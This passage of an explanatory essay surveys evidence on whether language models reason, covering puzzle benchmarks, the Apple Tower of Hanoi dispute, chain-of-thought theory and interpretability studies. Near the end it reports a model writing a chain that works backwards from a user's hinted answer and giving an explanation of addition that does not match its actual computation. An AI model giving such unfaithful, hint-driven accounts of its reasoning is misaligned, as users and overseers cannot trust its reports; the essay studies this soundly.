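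In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to school mathematics. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, varies the names and numbers in word problems, and a harder variant adds an irrelevant clause. In that variant, the baker's problem might become one about 8 boxes of 15 rolls, of which she sells 43 and five are slightly smaller than the rest. The smaller rolls still count, so 77 are left. A system that subtracts the five has reacted to the presence of a number, not its role in the story. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse with the extra clause. These results are now dated, but the design is still useful because anyone can generate new versions faster than they can leak into training data.

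### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A system can also pass a test by using what researchers call a shortcut, a rule that happens to fit the test questions. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles that test simple concepts such as "top and bottom" or "inside and outside". The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91% for people, 52% for the program that had won a public competition on puzzles of this type, and 25% for GPT-4.

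Two years later, reasoning models were doing extremely well on this kind of puzzle. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, examined whether models such as OpenAI's o3 were using the intended concepts. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. If those are also the only red objects in the examples, a solver could remove the red objects instead and get the right answer until the colours change. Quanta Magazine reports that the group found reasoning models could do very well with "surface-level" shortcuts.

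The title uses the distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does under the conditions of a particular test. People mostly use the distinction to excuse failures, as Arkoudas did for the tired person who makes a mistake but can correct it. Mitchell's group applied it to successes, since a high score can also misrepresent a system's competence.

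Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, can raise the model's score even if it has learned no general rule for solving them. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported a possible case in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that the 2025 problems were, if anything, easier. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data, but two exams are a small sample and the developers have not published the data.

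### Apple's four puzzles

Doubts of this kind led Shojaee and colleagues, who all worked at Apple and four of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, to puzzles whose size they could set exactly:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves them to the third peg one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
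- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

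The Tower of Hanoi became the most famous of the four because its solutions get long so quickly. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 discs out of the way, moves the largest one, and then moves the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

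Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and both were compared with versions that do not write a long chain of thought before answering. On small puzzles, these ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Past a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, all the models scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left.

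In a further experiment on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the researchers put the solution algorithm into the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This result is harder to explain away, because carrying out a procedure should take much less work than discovering it. Anyone who defines reasoning as exact rule application will find it stronger evidence against reasoning than a failure to find the solution.

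The models' uneven performance also suggests recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 trips. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because they could not inspect the training data.

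### Impossible crossings and long lists

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the results mostly reflected how the experiments were designed. He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best-known objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple team used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, and no more than five pairs can get across with that boat. A model that correctly answered that six pairs could not cross would still have scored zero.

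Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. In their published reply to critics, they explain that these puzzles need a larger boat, which changes the nature of the problem, and point out that most models had already failed at three pairs. Lawsen was right about the larger puzzles, but the objection does not explain the failures at three pairs.

He also argued that the solutions to the Tower of Hanoi were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for twelve discs (4,095 moves) but not thirteen. The Apple team has also dropped the towers above twelve discs. But the models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. The Interconnects essay *The rise of reasoning machines* overstates the point when it claims that models structurally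 cannot output enough tokens for this puzzle, since that is true only for the tallest towers.

An earlier version of Lawsen's paper had a calculation that matched the collapse much better. It assumed that a model must write out the whole list again at every step, which puts the limit at six or seven discs. Readers objected that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the paper. He now thinks that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and he cites an output in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". The programmer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (2025), saw similar behaviour in his own tests. He says that models decide early that hundreds of steps are too many, and then look for a way around them. He concludes that the puzzle tests whether a model can follow an algorithm more than it tests the kind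 of reasoning that mathematics needs.

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation either, because an illegal move makes a list of moves wrong whether or not the list is finished. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten discs, within the first 100 or so of 1,023.

Lawsen then changed the task, asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy, with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but admits that he ran too few trials for proper statistics. A more serious problem is that a model could produce the program from memory. It is a standard exercise in programming courses, and Shojaee and colleagues say that such solutions are probably in the training data. The test shows that the models can supply the algorithm, which few people doubted, but it removes the part of the task that the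 models had failed.

### How small errors become a collapse

If a solver gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to show how much a small gain in accuracy per step can matter over a long task. A solver that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps.

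For the Tower of Hanoi the formula gives the following. The token counts use Lawsen's ten per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

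At 99%, adding three discs takes the solver from passing most of the time to nearly always failing, although it does the same thing at every move. A sudden collapse doesn't prove that a system has switched from one way of working to another, or that it never had the method. The formula also suggests why supplying the algorithm didn't help. If the errors arise in carrying out the steps, a description of the steps won't remove them.

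The Apple team tested a related idea, that choosing tokens at random causes the errors. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always write the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% when tokens were chosen at random. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

However, the formula does not fit every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Small slips also cannot explain why a model fails an 11-trip puzzle after only four trips. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* itself notes that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

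### Replications and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still had difficulty at around eight discs. Two copies taking turns did worse and had difficulty from four discs on. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

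The results for River Crossing were very different once the researchers used only puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution takes 197 trips but is simple, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over, without ever separating an actor from his agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple routine exists. The number of moves is thus a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued. The finding is mixed evidence about recall, because the model can't have found many puzzles with 100 pairs on the web, but it needed only one short pattern to solve them.

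In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) have since tested six models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, all of which fit within the models' limits. They sorted the failures into wrong solutions and cases where the model gave up, claiming the task was too long. Abandoned attempts made up 73.4% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two models that Apple had studied most closely. The share was 10.7% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lawsen and Goedecke therefore seem to have been largely right about some models and largely wrong about others. Even for the first two models, abandoned attempts may explain only part of Apple's result, because Shojaee and colleagues filtered out answers that didn't follow the requested format.

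Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a model further on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. Some of these solutions came from the model itself and others from stronger models. Complaints about length in the model's chains of thought fell by more than half, and this training worked better than training on all correct solutions, with or without complaints. So part of the failure was one of performance, which a small amount of training could change. But the training examples were Tower of Hanoi solutions, so the model also got more practice at the puzzle.

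Newer models solve larger puzzles but still fail when the puzzles get hard enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model failed except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 Pro failed there but did best at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, passing every test up to level six. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube puzzles.

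Utsho and colleagues argue that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching, because genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also give the formula for compounding errors and say it leads to a sharp collapse, so a system that follows the right algorithm with occasional slips would collapse abruptly too. The unevenness across puzzles is better evidence for their view, because a model with a single general method for searching through possibilities should not be excellent at one kind of puzzle and poor at another.

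Two other results, both from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), support the opposite conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro still performed well on Blocks World after the researchers disguised the puzzle, so it wasn't relying on the familiar wording. The amount of text it wrote before answering also grew in proportion to the length of the plan, as one would expect if each step of a procedure takes a fixed amount of work.

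*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested exact execution more directly. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a string of 128 bits, and a single early error normally ruins the whole result. A small language model, using only about 5.5 billion weights at a time, computed such a string correctly over 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Recall can't explain the success, because the answer for a new text isn't stored anywhere. But the model needed software that kept its earlier work in view. In a harder version, where the system did the arithmetic itself, it also needed to take a vote among repeated answers. The result shows that a language model can follow a long algorithm exactly if it has the right support, which the models Apple tested did not have.

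In 2026 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. Quanta cites no test of this claim, and none of the replications above includes GPT-5.5 or a later model. It would not be hard to test the claim by running the solvable puzzles again on these models without tools, with the algorithm supplied in half the trials and with the pegs and people renamed.

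Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta that Apple had exposed the limit up to which training lets a model follow steps, which he calls the inference horizon. Newer models have pushed it further out, but unevenly, and he thinks they mostly still don't learn the algorithm. If he is right, GPT-5.5 would pass at eight discs and fail at some larger size that still fits within its limits. But a later model that only made fewer slips per move would also fail at some larger size. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the errors are scattered at random or begin where training examples run out.

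### Problems without a known answer

When an AI system solves a puzzle with a textbook solution, it may have recalled the solution rather than worked it out. Recall is a less likely explanation when the problem is new. Reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both critics of the field, wrote that even very successful mathematicians might list such a medal on their CVs for life. The organisers set new problems every year, so the models could not have looked up the solutions, though they could still draw on decades of earlier problems, as human contestants do.

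Research problems are a stronger test of reasoning, but one has to check how new each result is. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics. The AI may have already seen the solutions it rediscovered.

The unit distance problem is a better case. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the answer is five of the six pairs, achieved by two equilateral triangles that share a side, but for large n the problem was famous and unsolved. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it in a single attempt, according to Quanta. When asked whether a proof checker such as Lean had helped, Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. OpenAI published a summary that two human experts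 had rewritten with another model's help, rather than the model's original chain of thought.

Kambhampati accepts the achievement ("We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta) but disputes the explanation. He thinks models have absorbed so many examples of mathematical steps that they can stitch together a plausible result, which somebody can then verify. If the finished proof did not already exist, the model could not have retrieved it, so his "approximate retrieval" must include combining known steps into a new chain that holds up when experts check it. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from known steps. The remaining factual question is how the model chooses the next step, which nobody can tell from the proof alone.

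In *The Refutability Gap*, Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that much of this evidence isn't scientific. He starts from Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and applies it to claims that language models derive new science or have human-level general intelligence. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't check whether a finding is new. Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiments. Companies also often leave out the exchanges between the model and its human users, who may have supplied the decisive idea. And they tend not to report failed attempts, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Mossel proposes transparency guidelines to address these problems.

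His point about novelty is strongest where a solution might sit unnoticed in an old journal. It is weaker for a famous open problem, since specialists have spent years looking for a solution and would probably know of one. It doesn't apply where researchers generate the problem at random from far more possibilities than any training set could contain, as with the MD5 hash of a random text. Researchers can test claims like these even when the training data are secret.

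Unreported failures matter for some claims but not others. A model that fails 999 times before producing a correct proof of an open problem is unreliable, but the proof still needs an explanation, because random text has practically no chance of being a proof. Selection is a more serious worry when people choose the best attempt or steer the model towards it, because they then deserve part of the credit. Mossel's demand for full transcripts, which a rewritten summary does not meet, seems right in these cases.

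The same standard applies to the sceptics. When a model's training data is secret, a sceptic can respond to every success by suggesting that the model had seen something similar. No result could refute that suggestion unless the sceptic says how similar the material must have been. Kambhampati's prediction that the limit will move with training, but not disappear, is more useful because a model's results could prove it wrong.

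### What a failure or a success shows

Before concluding from a failure that a system lacks an ability, researchers have to rule out other explanations. The problem must have a solution, the answer must fit within the output limits, and the system must have tried. Apple's original tests did not meet the first two conditions for the largest puzzles, and *Lost in Context* shows that some models often do not try. Many of the wrong solutions in the later studies meet all three conditions, but even these may show only that the system cannot carry out a method reliably over hundreds of steps.

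Interconnects makes the stronger claim that individual failures can never prove that reasoning is absent. On this view, solving a few small, contained problems is enough to show that it exists. That is correct if the claim is only that models sometimes reason. It doesn't show that a model has a general method, such as one for adding numbers of any length, because a table of stored sums would also solve the small problems. Bubeck and Kambhampati disagree partly because they are arguing about these two different claims. One proof of a hard theorem can support the claim that models sometimes reason, but evidence for a general method requires success on problems of many sizes, including when the same problems are presented in different terms.

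Successes have alternative explanations too, such as contamination, shortcuts, or help from people or the harness. A good test excludes most of these in advance. A model can't pass by recalling base-10 answers if the sums are in base 9, or by recalling any stored answer if the inputs are random. Proving a famous open conjecture also rules out a stored solution, but that test works only once, because the published proof will be in the next model's training data.

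People rarely face such scrutiny. Nobody would conclude that a student can't reason because she made a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves for ten discs. The tower with 15 discs would take her over nine hours at one move per second. Interconnects compares a model that stops early with a student who leaves a very hard exam before the end, and notes that students write down steps they don't understand in the hope of partial credit. Shojaee and colleagues compare the models with each other on the puzzles and give no human scores in their main text.

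A fair comparison between people and models also requires equal conditions. A person who plays the Tower of Hanoi with real pegs can see where every disc is, whereas a model that answers in text has to keep track of the position itself. The model should therefore be compared with someone who has to write out every move without seeing the pegs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave their model help similar to seeing the pegs by restarting it from the current position every few moves, but it still failed at around eight discs. A patient adult with real pegs and written instructions would probably manage the 255 moves that eight discs require, and would notice an illegal one.

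## Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A reasoning model may write "7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 30 = 54" before it answers the baker's problem. People who call this text the model's reasoning can mean three different things: that the model answers better when it writes such text, that the text causes the answer, or that the text describes how the network arrived at the answer.

Any one of these can be true without the others. Extra text could help only because each token gives the network more computation, whatever the words are. Text could cause the answer without describing anything, for instance if a model had learned to use the word "aha" as a private mark for a carried 1. And a network that had found 54 before it wrote its first line could still write an accurate account of how it did so, even though the account played no part in producing the answer.

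Hardly anyone disputes that writing out steps improves a model's answers. Researchers disagree mostly about why it helps and how to describe it. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it works, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model and a lot of it isn't even useful.

### Why a single pass has a fixed depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the input, and every layer updates that list using the lists of earlier tokens. A transformer with 50 layers therefore performs 50 rounds of updates before it produces its next token, regardless of the input's length. A longer input only adds more lists to update in parallel during each round.

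Many long tasks can still be done in a fixed number of rounds, including addition, even though the carries seem to require working column by column. A carry reaches a column exactly when the digits in some column to its right sum to 10 or more and the digits in every column in between sum to 9. A circuit can check all these possibilities at once, so fixed depth alone doesn't explain why a model would add badly without writing out the carries.

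Keeping track of shuffled cups is harder. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and each of n instructions rearranges them in one of 60 permitted ways (the ones that an even number of swaps can produce). The solver has to give the final order. The solver could find the final position of a dial by adding up its turns, but this doesn't work for the cups because the order of the instructions matters. Nobody knows a method that solves the cup problem in a fixed number of rounds, however large n is.

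*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from the pair's earlier proof that a transformer that answers at once can't solve any problem outside the complexity class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and can read any number of inputs. The proof covers transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to number the positions in the text. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to place such transformers inside TC⁰.

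The cup puzzle is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most complexity theorists expect that TC⁰ circuits can't, but nobody has proved it. Under similar unproven assumptions, a transformer that answers at once cannot in general work out whether a chain of one-way links leads from one web page to another, or whether a long list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction.

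### How written steps lift the limit

Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so writing T tokens gives the model T sequential passes through the network. In the cup puzzle, it can write down the new order after every instruction. Each pass then only has to apply one instruction to the latest order, so n written steps are enough for n instructions.

Merrill and Sabharwal extend this to every algorithm by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction the machine moved. To continue, it needs the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the recorded moves to find that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol from that step. It matches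 positions by representing each one as a vector, chosen so that the product of two vectors equals 1 only if their positions are the same.

The result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)),

which means that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in about t(n) steps on inputs of length n, some transformer can solve it with about t(n) written tokens. Together with upper limits from the same paper, this gives a scale:

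| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding two long numbers |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading | Five cups |
| About n² | At least the problem of one-way links | Whether one page leads to another |
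| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Long lists of if-then rules |

The longer chains on this scale require a lot of computation. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of length n² has a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that polynomially many passes through a large transformer are probably impractical.

### From possible to trained models

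The limit on answering without written steps applies to every transformer, regardless of training. But it concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a network with enough layers can handle all cases up to any given length. The result about written steps shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training ever finds them. It also assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer reads from earlier tokens. So we can't conclude from these theorems whether Claude or GPT-5.5 runs an algorithm when it writes a chain of thought.

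He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, compared the theory with trained models. They trained small transformers on a puzzle equivalent to the five cups, with the running result written after every instruction. These models solved the puzzle at every length up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote the result only after every second instruction, or less often, also did no better than guessing. Without any chain, two-layer networks could follow about 8 instructions, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110.

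Another of their puzzles also has 60 possible answers, but in theory a fixed-depth circuit can solve it at any length. Small transformers without a chain of thought solved only a quarter of the cases with 128 instructions, because training didn't find that circuit.

He and colleagues then tested Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, on a verbal version of the cup-like puzzle. When the largest, Qwen3-32B, could write its full chain, it was right 62% of the time with four instructions and 29% with eight. Without a chain, no model exceeded 3%. He and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theorems, but fixed depth can't explain a failure at four instructions, since their own four-layer networks handled about 30 instructions. The large models also did just as badly without a chain on puzzles that a single pass can solve in principle. These failures show that the models had learned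 to do much less in one pass than their depth allows.

### Whether the steps cause the answer

In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that there is no guarantee that a chain has to be meaningful in any sense. According to the theory, a fixed string of dots can help because it gives the network more positions to work on in parallel, but no result passes from one dot to the next through the text. As He and colleagues put it, filler adds width but not depth, so it can replace a chain only on tasks that the network can do in one pass.

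Current open models lose much of their accuracy when filler replaces their chains of thought. He and colleagues let four reasoning models finish their chains on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, then replaced each chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

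A finished chain usually contains the answer as well as the steps, so the filler removes both, and this result doesn't prove that the model relies on the steps. When the researchers kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the model got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. The answer had already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of these shortened chains. Shuffling the sentences of a full chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any test. When the model gives its final answer, it seems mostly to copy it from the chain. These tests don't show how the answer got into the chain, which researchers can study by changing an early step and letting the model continue from there.

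Quanta Magazine reports that a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. But a step can seem useless only because another step does the same job. Suppose a model works out the baker's 54 rolls by two methods. Deleting either calculation leaves the answer unchanged, so testing one step at a time would make both seem unimportant, although the model might fail if both were deleted.

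In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group changed the training instead, replacing correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. This is good evidence that a chain can help without being correct. It is weaker evidence about models trained on correct chains, because a model that never sees a useful chain has to find another way to the answer, and other models may not use it. The group also found that a model trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote an invalid chain and still gave the right solution, so in those cases at least, the text can't have been an accurate record of a sound derivation.

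### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati explains these findings with his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, under which a model produces text resembling the reasoning in its training data. The chain of thought, on this view, adds text to the input that makes the right continuation more likely. He compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may help but it barely matters what the words are. He also argues that a language model is unlikely to describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because that would be much harder for it than guessing the solution.

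The hypothesis predicts that invalid or irrelevant text will often work as well as valid text, and that models will improve most in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. Much of the evidence fits both predictions, but the second also fits the view that models learn to reason best where they get reliable feedback.

The theory of fixed depth counts against Kambhampati's argument about difficulty, because for problems like the cup puzzle, writing the steps is easier than guessing the solution. Each step is easy to write because it applies one instruction to a known order, but guessing the final order from a long list of instructions in a single pass is probably impossible.

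He and colleagues also found that shuffling the individual tokens of a chain reduced accuracy to the level reached with no chain, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. If the words only triggered recall, they should retain some of their effect in a different order. But scrambled text may simply disrupt the model's processing, so this result isn't decisive.

Problems with random inputs are harder for the hypothesis to explain. Qwen3-32B could at most have retrieved the steps, as with new proofs, because there are 60⁸, or about 170 trillion, different lists of eight instructions. Each step in this puzzle only requires looking up one rearrangement in the prompt, but each lookup has to use the result of the previous one, and a chain of lookups connected this way is an algorithm. The hypothesis's most distinctive and most easily tested claim is that the content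 of the words barely matters.

### Two-step inference inside the network

Researchers can also look for intermediate steps that the model never writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for parts of the network that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, many of which become active for a recognisable concept such as Texas. They traced which features activate which others, then tested their account by changing the features in the original model.

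In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could answer by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised, or by first identifying Texas and then its capital. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" activated "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce. The trace also showed such a direct link, though, so the model was using both routes at once.

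Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that one model makes two-step inferences without writing them down, but not how often it does so.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the effect on a larger scale and in newer models. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. These patterns let them read which unspoken words are active in the middle of the network and replace one with another. When they gave a model a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" was active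 although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts with two steps, such exchanges produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The pattern for "ant" might already contain some of the pattern for "6", so that the exchange inserts the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using the concept before it had computed the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in another example, 21, then 42, then 49 became the most active word from layer to layer.

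A failed exchange is harder to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut, or the method may have missed the relevant pattern, because it only finds concepts whose name is a single token. Some tasks also don't depend on these patterns. When the researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage and asked it for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task.

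### Rules, heuristics or both

Addition shows why it can be hard to say whether a network follows a rule. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combined, they give 95.

Combining an estimate with the correct last digit gives the exact total whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, even though estimating sounds like a heuristic, a rough method that usually works. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95, which is 3 away, because the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. This procedure is not the column method, and it works for much longer numbers only if the estimate is still within 5 of the total.

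The part that handles last digits is also quite general. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation from the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so its volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model had learned a small addition table and used it even where nothing in the text looked like a sum.

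Whether this evidence shows reasoning depends on the definition. If reasoning means applying exact rules, the model may reason about two-digit sums, but not by the column method. The Dallas inference passes through a concept linking question and answer, as Nwadike and colleagues require, but it takes place within a fixed number of layers, so it is not adaptive search. Boghossian requires that a reasoner draw the conclusion because of the premises. The exchange experiments suggest that the model meets a causal version of this requirement, since changing the premise changes the conclusion, but they don't show that anything in the network takes the premise to support the conclusion.

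In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) rejects the word "reasoning" for what language models do. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that turns each context x into a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. Training fits this function to the data without enforcing logic. If the model seems to follow a rule that leads from x to y, this means only that κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ for some small δ, so the model can still produce something else with probability up to δ. Højer concludes that the model reproduces regularities in its data and that "inference", in the statistical sense, would be a better word.

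His description is correct but does not establish the conclusion. A program that adds perfectly can also be written as a Markov kernel, with δ = 0. The description specifies which outputs follow which inputs but not how the system computes them, so it can't distinguish a lookup table from an algorithm. The exchange experiments do provide evidence about how the system computes its outputs. Højer's measure is still useful for testing reliability, because a system that applies a rule should have a small δ even when someone rewords the problem.

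### Whether the steps describe the computation

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge written steps by their validity and faithfulness. Steps are valid if each one follows from what came before, and faithful if they match what the system did. The line "7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 20 = 54" is invalid because 7 × 12 is 84, but it would be faithful if a model really reached 54 that way.

Lindsey and colleagues found the opposite case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a valid justification of the total, and might satisfy Arkoudas, but the network didn't compute the total that way. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through a separate process that didn't require explanations.

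That explanation came after the answer, but a chain written before the answer can also mislead. In another test, the same model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem instead used the square root of 64, which the model could compute, it always found 8, whatever the hint.

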